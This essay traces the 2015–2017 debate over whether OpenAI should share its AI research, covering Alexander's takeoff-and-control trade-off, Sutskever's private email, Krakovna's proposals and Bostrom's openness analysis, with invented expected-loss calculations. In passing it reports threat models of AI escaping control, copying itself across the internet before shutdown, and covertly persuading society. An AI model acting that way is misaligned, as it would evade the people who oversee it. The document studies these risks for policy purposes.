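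Alexander also addressed the worry that a company might use AI to become enormously powerful. He replied that governments break up companies that grow too big and regulate those that exploit people. A company could avoid this only by becoming stronger than the state before the state noticed, and he guessed that officials would act against anyone even a quarter as powerful as they were. Only a hard takeoff would be fast enough, he argued, and distributing AI would not help then because there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled. If the AI did stay obedient throughout the takeoff, Dr. Evil would become a real danger, and it would be foolish to give him the research.

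A company could still build such an AI in secret and take over. Alexander said he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google's Larry Page, but again he did not think losing it would be comparable to extinction. He pointed out that America had once been the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had mostly failed to press its advantage. That is a single case, and the monopoly lasted only four years.

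### Where openness helps and where it harms

Alexander described publication as a trade-off that depends on whether AI improves quickly or slowly and whether it is easy or hard to control, which gives four cases.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Openness helps. Many people have AIs of similar strength, and no company can dominate through sole possession. | Openness helps and harms. Outsiders can find faults while systems are still weak, but careless owners can run faulty copies. |
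| Hard takeoff | Openness probably harms. Whoever first runs the published system, possibly Dr. Evil, commands a superintelligence. | Openness harms most. A careless developer launches before a careful one has finished testing, and nobody can undo it. |

Alexander saw the benefit of openness in a slow takeoff with easy control, and its main risk in a fast takeoff with hard control. He said little about a slow takeoff with hard control, because he assumed that if AI improved slowly, people would be able to adjust it until it cooperated. They might not, since even an obvious fault can take years to repair, and a company with a product to sell may not wait. If takeoff is fast and control is easy, secrecy is also dangerous, because the first laboratory to build an obedient superintelligence would be the only one to have it.

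Alexander also became less definite about whether we are in the dangerous case. The Future of Life Institute reposted what appears to be an earlier wording of the Slate Star Codex essay, in which he says he thinks we live in a world where AI improves quickly and is very difficult to control. In the wording now on his blog, he only asks what would follow if we did. The later version is easier to defend, because even a modest chance of the dangerous case may make publication too risky.

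This example uses invented numbers. In "the dangerous case", takeoff is hard and AI is difficult to control. In "the safe case", takeoff is slow and control is easy. The example ignores the other two combinations. Extinction counts as a loss of 100, and lasting rule by one company counts as a loss of 10. In the dangerous case, publication raises the chance of extinction from 50 to 80 percent. In the safe case, it lowers the chance of one-company rule from 25 to 5 percent. Multiplying each chance by the size of the loss gives the expected losses.

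| Invented example | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous case | 80 | 50 |
| Safe case | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Publication adds 30 to the loss in the dangerous case and reduces it by 2 in the safe one. If *p* is the probability of the dangerous case, the two effects balance when 30*p* = 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/32, or 6.25 percent. Someone who puts the dangerous case at 5 percent should therefore favour publication, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should oppose it, even though they think AI will probably be slow and manageable.

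In general, the break-even probability is *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of openness in the safe case and *H* is its harm in the dangerous one. Alexander used no figures, but in effect he argued that *H* is far larger than *B*. The public replies and some later writing give reasons to doubt both quantities.

### Whether a download is enough

Three days before Alexander's essay, the machine learning professor Neil Lawrence argued that published algorithms are less useful than they seem. In The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, he compared a learning algorithm to a cake recipe, which produces nothing without ingredients (data) and somewhere to bake them (a very large computing facility). He wrote that the ideas behind recent progress had all come from universities, and that a lack of data and computers had held them back. He suspected that Google and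 Facebook shared their methods so freely because they knew their real value lay in the data they kept.

Lawrence warned that what OpenAI shared might not help the public much. The same point counts against Alexander, because a careless developer who has only the shared methods can't build anything either. Hibbard thought that whoever built the first human-level AI would need enormous computers. He later added, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, that algorithms would be no great advantage to bad actors because their systems would mainly need data about the world. Even an internal OpenAI email, quoted by Willison (2024), assumed that the unscrupulous builder would need an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

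If only a few developers could use the plans, publishing them would do less harm. Suppose publication raised the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points instead of 30. The break-even probability would then be 2/7, or about 29 percent, so a person would need to think the dangerous case much more likely before opposing openness.

But a shortage of computers also reduces the good that openness does. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* observes that researchers without backing from big technology companies cannot afford to run the code they are free to use. A later paper, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. If the shortage halves both *B* and *H*, the break-even probability stays at 6.25 percent. It may even fall, because those with enough hardware to use the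 plans are mostly large companies. Dr. Amoral, whom Alexander imagined with a supercomputer, could well work for one of them.

The answer also depends on what a laboratory publishes. Lawrence's comparison covers papers and code, but a laboratory that releases trained weights is giving away the finished system.

Another weak point in Alexander's argument is that it requires Dr. Good to be ahead. If the leading laboratory is careless, its secrecy protects nobody, and publication adds little to a risk that is already high. Musk said years later that Page did not care about safety. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, described Page as expecting advanced AI to be friendly automatically and as likely to object to attempts to align it. Neither Musk nor Yudkowsky was neutral. If they were right, though, Alexander was wrong to treat rule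 by Page as an alternative to extinction, since an AI that Page's company had not aligned would not leave him in charge. Hibbard raised a similar doubt when he asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was really good.

### Whether governments would step in

Alexander trusted governments to notice a company that was growing too powerful, but Hibbard thought AI's complexity made it an ideal subject for regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulator. A company that sold AI to the public could also gain power without challenging the state, by shaping what voters want, and it might never look even a quarter as strong as the government. Many internet services are free to users because advertisers and political campaigns pay to persuade them. Hibbard expected future AI to slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, which would eventually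 let it control society. He feared this outcome most because it would grow so naturally out of what companies already did.

He didn't think a slow takeoff would produce many AIs of about equal strength either, though Alexander and Altman had both assumed it would. Few institutions could afford the first AIs, and each AI would earn money that paid for more intelligence, which would earn more money. He therefore expected a world "shaped by a few large AIs".

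The government might also side with the company. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a later essay, describes a secret project whose leaders tell the president that their technology is dangerous and that they need help keeping it from China. If the president agrees and somebody then exposes the project, the president will consider that person a traitor, when he might otherwise have taken the disclosure as a reason to shut the project down.

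If governments are this unreliable, secrecy is riskier than the example assumed. If secrecy raised the chance of one-company rule to 65 percent in the safe case, while publication still kept it at 5 percent, openness would save 6 instead of 2, and the break-even probability would rise to about 17 percent.

Like Alexander, Hibbard relied on governments. He accepted that open source might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but thought they could not hide, because their projects would use so much computing power and interact so much with the outside world. He expected governments to find them with the help of AI and stop them if public opinion demanded it. Alexander expected governments to restrain a monopolist. Hibbard's view requires more of them, because a government that is late to break up a monopoly can try again, but it may not get a second chance to stop Dr. Amoral.

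### Whether one ruler is so much better than none

The example's answer depends heavily on counting rule by one company as a tenth as bad as extinction. Alexander could treat such rule lightly because he pictured Page with a superintelligent adviser and enough wealth for everyone. But a worse ruler is easy to imagine, and an AI that enforced his wishes could keep him or his chosen successors in power indefinitely, an option no past dictatorship has had.

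Yudkowsky feared extinction at least as much as Alexander did, but he did not think it was the worst outcome. In the 2017 document he imagined a universe where 99.9 percent of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided that minds running on computers were not people. He called this "plausibly much worse than paperclips", where "paperclips" means a misaligned AI that destroys everything.

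If one-company rule is as bad as extinction, openness in the example saves 20 instead of 2, and the break-even probability rises to 40 percent. If it is twice as bad, the break-even probability is 57 percent. Yudkowsky still wanted secrecy. He thought that extinction would follow automatically if the code for such an AI leaked, so his probability for the dangerous case was far above any of these thresholds. Giving more weight to tyranny therefore supports openness only for people who think there is a fair chance that AI will be controllable. Yudkowsky treated the risk of tyranny as a reason to be strict about who ran the secret project.

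### Openness about what?

Hibbard wrote his reply to defend a petition, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he, Goertzel and colleagues had called for openness about what AI is used for and how it works, including open source code. His model was the public anger at Volkswagen, which had been able to misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He wanted people to be just as angry about any large secret AI project, so that the best developers would refuse to work on one.

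Ben Goertzel, who had rejected the Singularity Institute's "scary idea" in 2010, made a different case for openness in *Transparent AGI* (2016). He granted that any given AI might be safer with a small, well-chosen group than with everyone, but he thought the way people develop an AI affects what sort of AI they get. He argued that an open project would draw on more varied talent and would not have commercial goals to blind its members to certain risks. He thought secrecy made sense if advanced AI depended on one simple trick. But he expected it to need years of work on many components, in which case employees would change jobs and the secrets would leak anyway. He didn't claim to have a conclusive argument for openness, only that his opponents had none for secrecy. He offered little evidence that open projects make safer systems, as opposed to good ones. His main example was Linux, which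 its developers can patch when they find a flaw, and that may not be possible with an advanced AI.

Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, supported half of the petition. On 15 March 2016, in Hibbard's discussion thread *Getting the word out about the petition*, she wrote that the public should know what AI is used for and how it works, but that releasing the code of advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if it had bugs or no safeguards against bad actors. She noted that OpenAI seemed to agree. An interviewer had asked one of its researchers what would happen if the laboratory found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. The researcher made a much weaker promise than Altman had made to Levy, replying "We'd have to talk about it" and adding that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and that "in that sense the name of the company is a misnomer".

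That August, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) surveyed the debate, linking to Alexander's essay, a response that was probably Hibbard's, and Bostrom's paper. Krakovna thought that complete secrecy and complete openness were both bad, and that developers could decide separately about each kind of information. She considered papers and data essential to research and fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them when the results depend on settings that need a lot of adjustment. She thought the full code of a general AI would be extremely unsafe to release, because anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down.

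Her most original proposal was that a developer could publish the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values, without Dr. Amoral learning anything about how to build the machine. If the owners of Bostrom's paperclip factory had done this, somebody might have pointed out what their goal omitted.

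The proposal works less well for systems that learn. Lawrence had explained that programmers do not control every decision such a system makes, because its behaviour depends on the data as well as the algorithm. Outsiders can see from a published objective what the developer rewarded, but the trained system may have learned something else. Krakovna also admitted that it would be hard to verify what a company was sharing, or to enforce any rule about it. She suggested that the leading companies agree on guidelines, which she thought had little downside.

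### Whether the race had already begun

At the end of his essay, Alexander wondered why people who had read Bostrom would found OpenAI. He hoped that they knew something he didn't, or that they had made a simple mistake and would correct it. But people in the field had given him the impression that various Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected, and that no Dr. Good could keep up and still be careful. He feared that OpenAI was therefore "an act of desperation", a gamble that help from academics and open-source programmers would put a safety-minded laboratory in the lead. If so, he hoped OpenAI would have some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

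The founders' emails partly support Alexander. Altman and Musk believed they were in a race, and Brockman hoped that openness would win over researchers. But they were trying to get ahead of a company whose power they feared, and they wrote much less about gaining time for safety tests, which Alexander saw as the only thing that could have justified the gamble.

MIRI had welcomed OpenAI on the day of the launch. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman and was optimistic that their laboratory would produce promising work on alignment. In November 2021 he added a correction, in which he recalled that he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had expressed only the optimism. The public reactions of people who worked on AI risk are therefore not a reliable guide to their private views.

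MIRI's staff were more open about their worries by October 2016, when they took questions on an internet forum (MIRI 2016). Rob Bensinger grouped OpenAI with DeepMind as laboratories that mainly made AI more capable but were unusually interested in long-term safety. He said that each additional leading laboratory created more opportunities for conflict and arms races, and that more research money would bring general AI sooner. But he also said that OpenAI might become a useful mediator between the other laboratories, because it was a non-profit that wanted to work with others. His colleague Malo Bourgon added that even alignment research might need careful handling, because a design for a safe AI could give hints about how to build an unsafe one.

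Yudkowsky's ideal was a project that published nothing. He told Horgan that if he ruled the world he would set up a Manhattan Project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where people could study general AI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. He saw roughly no hope of this happening. In the 2017 document he explained why the project would need a long lead. He expected that for at least a year its AI would be powerful but not yet safe to use, and that anyone with the code could meanwhile remove the safeguards and run it at full power. If only the key ideas leaked, a rival might still build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. These figures were his guesses, but given them, a lead of a few months would not have reassured him.

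Yudkowsky believed that Hassabis had been trying to build up such a lead at DeepMind until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race, and probably got us all killed". Alexander, by contrast, had described OpenAI as a response to a race that already existed. Musk did not start the fashion for openness, since the large companies were publishing papers and code before OpenAI existed. It is harder to say whether OpenAI made the competition worse, and Alexander revised his view in 2026.

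MIRI applied Yudkowsky's reasoning to its own work in November 2018, when it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how open researchers should be about dangerous work.

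## OpenAI's private answer to the objection, January–March 2016

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis emailed Elon Musk about OpenAI. He had noticed Musk, Altman and their colleagues praising open-source AI in interviews, and he presumed they realised it was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem. He said there were many good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments, mentioned "other important considerations" without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

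Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever answered 48 minutes after that, agreeing that OpenAI should become less open as AI drew nearer, and Musk replied "Yup" within five minutes. The published thread contains no answer to Hassabis and nothing from Altman or Brockman.

OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email on 5 March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit, as evidence that Musk had never expected it to open-source artificial general intelligence. The post's main text quotes the email but stops just before Sutskever's reason for sharing in the meantime, which was recruitment. The missing words were public by the next day, when Willison quoted them. The name of the person who had prompted the exchange became public later. Black bars cover the sender's name in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but the version from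 the 2026 trial, in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), includes Hassabis's name.

### A warning from a rival

Hassabis had reasons to want OpenAI to be less open. He ran DeepMind, the laboratory Musk most wanted OpenAI to beat. Three weeks earlier, by Altman's account, DeepMind had been trying to win back OpenAI's first recruits, and the promise of openness had helped attract them. The interviews also portrayed Google, DeepMind's owner, as the company the world needed protection from.

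But DeepMind also stood to gain from OpenAI's openness, since its researchers could use whatever OpenAI published. If Hassabis had cared only about winning, he might have said nothing. He was also passing on Alexander's argument, which is no weaker because a competitor forwarded it.

The founders could easily have dismissed a warning from Hassabis. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes him as a huge theme of the documents from the lawsuit. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". Nando de Freitas, who had reported directly to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of what the founders wrote about the laboratory "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said its staff were simply scientists trying to do good things with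 intelligence. De Freitas also had an interest. But in January 2016, Sutskever answered the argument without discussing its sender.

### What Sutskever conceded

Sutskever's reply is three sentences long. In the first, he restated the objection that publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. This would be dangerous if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI and the unsafe AI then went through a hard takeoff. He did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. But he did not dispute any step of the argument, and in his second sentence he accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

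His summary makes Alexander's Dr. Amoral unscrupulous. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Dr. Amoral is careless and in a hurry, but he may mean well. If only unscrupulous people were dangerous, a laboratory could safely share its work with respectable colleagues, but if careless people are dangerous too, it has to ask whether those colleagues and its own staff are careful enough.

Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, and Altman had offered one on launch day, when he told Levy that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. Sutskever instead answered that OpenAI would stop sharing before sharing became dangerous.

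This gave up much of the founding argument. The founders wanted to spread AI so that nobody would hold it alone. If OpenAI stopped sharing as it came close to success, other people would lack its technology just when a monopoly would be most dangerous. They would have to trust OpenAI's intentions, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Google's.

It also isn't clear that closing late would work. Someone would have to notice that AI was close, and OpenAI had written at its launch that this would be hard to predict. By then, competitors would have years of OpenAI's papers. If Sutskever was right that ideas mattered more than computers, those papers would give a careless developer much of what it needed. In Alexander's example, Dr. Good publishes the basic principles and holds off on building the machine, which is almost exactly what Sutskever proposed.

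Sutskever may have thought the early papers were harmless because human-level AI was so far away. He guessed that it might arrive in "some number of decades" in a podcast interview, which Muehlhauser (2016) transcribed later that month in *Sutskever on Talking Machines*. His colleague Andrej Karpathy was similarly cautious when OpenAI's researchers took questions on Reddit in the laboratory's first months. In one exchange published by Futurism, a reader asked whether a computer from the distant future would make it possible to build general AI in a few weeks. Karpathy replied that he wouldn't know what to do with it right away, because the field also lacked data and algorithms. On that view, a few years of publication would bring Dr. Amoral only slightly closer to a dangerous machine.

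Even so, Sutskever's plan left little time for safety work. He told the podcast's interviewer that theoretical research on safety would be nice, but that he didn't see clearly how anyone could do it. He expected the questions to become clearer once researchers were building systems that learned their own goals, so much of the work on control would happen late. In a hard takeoff, there might be very little time between the first such systems and a superhuman one. Anything OpenAI had published in the meantime could shorten that period by helping its competitors catch up.

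### Two meanings of "open"

Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the laboratory's name means that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

Most people would call a laboratory open if it released papers, code or trained weights that showed others how its technology works. By Sutskever's definition, a laboratory could keep all of these secret and still be open, as long as everyone benefited from what it made.

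Suppose a company discovers a cure for a common disease. It gives everyone the pills for free but keeps the formula secret. Patients get well, and if the formula could also be used to make a poison, nobody outside the company can do so. But nobody else can make or improve the pills, and patients have no alternative if the company starts to charge. The company can stop giving away pills whenever it likes, but it cannot take back the formula after publishing it.

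The other names the founders considered in 2015 suggest that they were thinking about power. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Musk suggested "Freemind" in emails shown at the trial, as a contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" mindset. Altman briefly preferred "Axon" but came to think that Freemind "definitely conveys the right spirit". Sharing the science is a way to keep any one group from controlling AI, because it lets other people build their own. If only the benefits are shared, whoever keeps the science can still decide what those benefits are and who receives them.

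Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". He gave no other reason, though he may have had others, since he was writing quickly to colleagues who knew the public case. The email gives OpenAI two grounds for becoming less open, that sharing had become dangerous or that it was no longer needed for recruitment, and these could arise at different times. OpenAI might come close to building a dangerous AI while it still needed publications to attract staff. Or it might become famous and rich enough to hire without them while such AI was still decades away, and so lose its recruitment reason for sharing long before sharing was dangerous.

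### What OpenAI told outsiders

Sutskever used almost the same definition publicly in the Reddit session, where he wrote that the "Open" in the name meant OpenAI wanted "everyone to benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible". He said the best strategy at the time was to publish papers and release code, but that OpenAI would constantly re-evaluate this. If one of its discoveries ever made it easy to build something malicious, he said, OpenAI would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result".

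Another reader asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. Brockman replied that it would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled, because only the mission of benefiting humanity was immutable and "everything else is a tactic". He said that being quite open had the best impact at the time, though even then OpenAI might, as a very rare exception, write proprietary code for a company if an important collaboration required it.

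The researchers did seem sincere about sharing in the short term. Readers asked how research could be open if it depended on private data, which was close to Neil Lawrence's objection in The Guardian. Wojciech Zaremba answered that OpenAI would mostly use public datasets. If it came to rely on a company's private data, it would try to persuade the company to release an anonymised version, or else use as little of the data as possible.

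Brockman planned to tell the press much the same thing. On 21 March 2016 he sent Musk his proposed answers to a fact checker at Wired, a technology magazine preparing an article about OpenAI. The fact checker had asked whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be in the longer term. For example, he wrote, it might be wiser "not to immediately share" a dangerous technology. He added that OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits of all of our research", whatever it held back. Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

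These answers differ slightly from Sutskever's email. Sutskever had written that it would make sense to be less open, while Brockman told the fact checker only that openness might not remain the best approach. Brockman's "immediately" also suggests a delay, whereas Sutskever was content for OpenAI not to share the science at all. Brockman justified sharing by its benefit to the world and did not mention recruitment.

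Brockman's promise about benefits has no exceptions, but it is unclear what would break it. He did not explain whether a laboratory that charges for its AI is still giving the benefits away, or who would decide how to divide them.

The fact checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best chance against a malicious AI in private hands. Altman had more or less said so on launch day. Brockman instead described AI that extends individual human wills as the most promising path, and wrote that OpenAI was building an organisation that could take the best action "regardless of what the answer turns out to be".

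### A consistent plan or an overstated promise

The founders may have planned from the beginning to share first and close later. Altman expected in June 2015 to keep some work private, and in November he wanted any dangerous release to require the board's approval. The certificate of incorporation promised open source only "when applicable". Sutskever's email and the Reddit answers are also consistent with such a plan, as is an OpenAI researcher's remark, which Krakovna noticed in March, that the company's name was in a sense a misnomer. OpenAI also said publicly, on an undated "About" page, that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

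The founders agreed that openness was conditional, but they had not decided what sign of danger would end the sharing, and they never added the rule about the board's consent to the bylaws. When a Reddit reader asked about an ethics committee, Sutskever said that for the time being it consisted of Musk and Altman.

The other reading is that the founders promised the public more than they believed. The best evidence is Altman's launch-day statement to Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The launch announcement did not warn that OpenAI might become less open later, and Fortune (2015) reported three days afterwards that the founders would fund research that could be widely shared. These statements came before Sutskever's email, so they might reflect a view that the founders then revised. That cannot explain the tax application, which OpenAI dated 1 September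 2016, eight months after the email. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI wrote in the application that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis". It also called regular sharing "central to the mission", although Brockman had said on Reddit that everything except the mission was a tactic.

A tax application describes present intentions, and OpenAI did intend to share in 2016. A year later, it used looser wording for the State of California, saying that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". But an official who read only the tax application would not have guessed that OpenAI's research director thought it was fine to withhold the science.

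The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports much of each. The founders' private view was fairly steady, and they disclosed most of it to people who asked. They do not seem to have been hiding that OpenAI might become less open. The Reddit session was partly aimed at potential recruits, who had most reason to care, and Brockman told them plainly that safety would come before openness. He also gave the Wired fact checker a qualified answer when a simple yes would have made better publicity. But far more people probably heard that OpenAI would give its technology to everyone than heard the qualification. The founders also did not say in these public answers that they were sharing partly to hire.

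Brockman promised on Reddit that OpenAI would be transparent about any change in approach, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe!" OpenAI could end its policy of openness at its own discretion, possibly without telling the people who relied on it. Bostrom soon argued that openness of this kind is not a commitment.

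## Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness, 2016–2017

In the spring of 2016, Bostrom examined the effects of openness one at a time in the report *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. It was circulating by 4 May, when the technology publisher O'Reilly linked to it in *Four short links* (2016), a list of recommended reading. A peer-reviewed version, Bostrom (2017), appeared in the journal *Global Policy* the following February. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his conclusions tentative.

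Bostrom thanked others for their comments, including Hassabis, who had warned Musk about openness that January, and Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the other two founders of DeepMind, OpenAI's main competitor. This doesn't mean that they agreed with him or shaped his conclusions.

Bostrom asked what effect a little more openness would have in a field where researchers already published a great deal. Unless he said otherwise, he used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely.

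### Why more openness looks good at first

When a laboratory releases a program, one more person can use it at almost no cost and without depriving anyone who already has it. Openness therefore spreads existing techniques faster in the short run. Bostrom expected this gain to be small because so much was already public.

Over several years, openness also affects how much companies spend on research. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that firms invest in new ideas partly because a temporary monopoly lets them profit. A rule that made every AI company publish could therefore reduce research spending. Bostrom argued that companies would still spend something, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and because a firm that does its own research is better at using other people's. A firm may also own something that becomes more valuable when an idea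 is free. For example, a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if every competitor copies the method. Openness also spares researchers from repeating one another's work and negotiating over patents. Bostrom could not say whether such a rule would speed up AI or slow it down.

When a single laboratory decides to publish more than its commercial interest requires, as OpenAI had, the effect is easier to judge because other firms keep their incentives. Bostrom thought this would probably speed up AI, especially if the laboratory worked on theory rather than products that competed with commercial ones. But this isn't certain, and he cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which philanthropic research can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

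Bostrom expected faster progress to be good on balance in the years before AI became extremely capable. For example, self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of the estimated 1.2 million road deaths a year. He assumed that job losses would resemble those from earlier automation, which hurt many workers but made societies much richer. He was concerned about autonomous weapons, surveillance by oppressive governments and failures of complicated automated systems, but thought that benefits in the same areas, such as less crime through better surveillance, were about as plausible.

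Bostrom acknowledged that this is mostly an extrapolation from earlier technologies. He sounded more worried in a Financial Times interview that July, Thornhill's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), where he asked whether it was good to give "potential despots" tools that would protect them against insurrection. A laboratory that publishes basic research cannot easily avoid giving them such tools, because the same learning methods can serve a hospital or a secret police force.

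### Faster progress

For the long term, Bostrom judged openness by its effects on the control problem and the political problem. The most obvious effect of openness is that advanced AI might arrive sooner.

Whether faster AI development is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would sharply reduce the death rate, a delay of even one year could lead to tens of millions more deaths, so people who care mainly about those now alive have a strong reason to hurry. People who give future generations equal weight have much less reason, because a civilisation that might last for millions of years would lose little by starting a year late compared with never starting at all. Earlier AI could also help prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease, if it arrived first.

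Faster AI progress also leaves less time to solve the control problem, which matters unless safety research speeds up in proportion. Bostrom expected it to lag, because safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway and so would gain less from more openness than other researchers. Suppose that advanced AI needs 20 more years of research and the methods for controlling it need 19. If openness makes AI research 25 percent faster and control research 5 percent faster, the AI arrives after 16 years and the control methods after about 18.

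These figures are invented, and Bostrom would have thought 25 percent far too high. He expected a small increase in openness to change the date only modestly, so he gave acceleration little weight compared with the effect on competition.

The same publication can shorten a leader's lead by a much larger fraction than it shortens the world's time to prepare. If it brings the whole field forward by three months, the world loses three months out of what may be decades of preparation. But if it brings a follower three months closer to a leader who was six months ahead, the leader loses half the time it could have spent on safety at the end. Earlier safety work may not make up for this, because some of the work may be possible only once the AI exists.

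### A lead that is too short to use

If all AI developers have the same ideas and code, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them are close to the front. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a set of slides for a talk, Bostrom guessed that the leading developer would be a couple of years ahead of the next if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything. He put question marks after the first two estimates.

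In one of his examples, a laboratory has finished an AI but needs six more months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. If the laboratory is two years ahead, it can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. But if it is only three months ahead, a rival catches up halfway through. The laboratory must then either run its AI without controls or leave the decision to the rival, in which case its own caution makes the world safer only if the rival is cautious too.

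The example assumes that some of the control work has to be done last. If researchers could finish it beforehand, on paper or with weaker systems, the laboratory would not need to pause. Bostrom left open whether they could, but argued that a control method might depend on the details of the particular system, in which case a developer would have to pause to use it.

The laboratory also cannot count on all its rivals to wait. Bostrom argued that if enough developers are near the front, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Alexander had made much the same point with Dr. Amoral. Bostrom added that a larger group would find it harder to agree on a common standard of caution. An agreement to wait protects careful developers only if everyone who could overtake them joins it and keeps to it, which is less likely when there are more of them.

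This argument is weaker if developers do not decide independently. For instance, a government that controlled the supply of advanced chips might be able to stop thirty laboratories almost as easily as three. The argument also depends, as Alexander's did, on the leading developer being careful.

Bostrom's other example is a safety measure that makes the AI worse at its work. Suppose a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company that uses the safe AI will fall behind any rival that has similar computing power and uses the unsafe one. But if the company belongs to a coalition with 200 times the rival's computing power, and speed rises in proportion, its safe AI will be twice as fast as the rival's unsafe one.

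The handicap might last only until someone finds a safe design that is just as fast. If nobody does, Bostrom thought a developer with a long enough lead might bring about global coordination, which could permanently stop anyone from launching the faster but more dangerous kind of AI. The leader, or those it persuaded to help, would then have to decide what everyone else may build. OpenAI's founders feared Google having that sort of power, but Bostrom thought it might be the only way to keep a safe but slow AI from losing to an unsafe one.

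Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had already built a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. But in 2016 he had little evidence about whether real developers would pause if they could.

A decade later, Bostrom still thought that time at the end of development was especially valuable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumed that safety research would go fastest in the first weeks or months after a working system existed, when researchers could study the system itself. In many versions of his model, a short pause at that stage was worth the delay. He found a voluntary pause by the leader relatively attractive, because it would end when a competitor caught up and would not require a new regulator. However, strong competition leaves less room for such a pause, and he estimated that the leading company was a few months ahead,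 which is about the lead he had once guessed for a very open field.

### Who would hold power

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that closer competition makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits of AI for itself. He quoted Musk's launch-day argument that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". The value of spreading AI widely depends on who would otherwise take control of it and what they would do with it.

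Bostrom accepted that people who care about their own future could more plausibly favour a close race, since it would increase the chance that everyone gets something. In an enormously rich civilisation, a person with a small share of the resources might live nearly as well as one with a large share, and far better than one with nothing.

But even if openness gives everyone the same algorithms, developers with the most computers still have an advantage, and computers cost money. Whoever had wealth and power before advanced AI would then roughly keep it afterwards. Computing power is spread over many countries, governments can partly control it, and Bostrom thought one company was less likely to monopolise it than to make a decisive discovery in secret. Anyone who would rather leave AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary people than to whichever laboratory made that discovery therefore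 has a reason to favour openness.

The effect is different if people already have enough computers and only lack an idea. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ, and all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. For a team of *n* people who share everything among themselves, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e⁻ⁿʳʸ and *q*ᵏ.

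If *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members, *p* is about 9.5 percent and *q* about 63 percent. If building the AI takes only one idea, the team is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it takes three, the lone researcher's chance falls to 0.09 percent and the team's to 25 percent, so the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. In a closed field, where each group has to find everything for itself, the chance of success can rise much faster than the size of the group.

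In an open field, everyone has access to the first two ideas, and whoever adds the third wins. If every researcher is equally likely to find it, the team of ten is only ten times as likely to win as the lone researcher.

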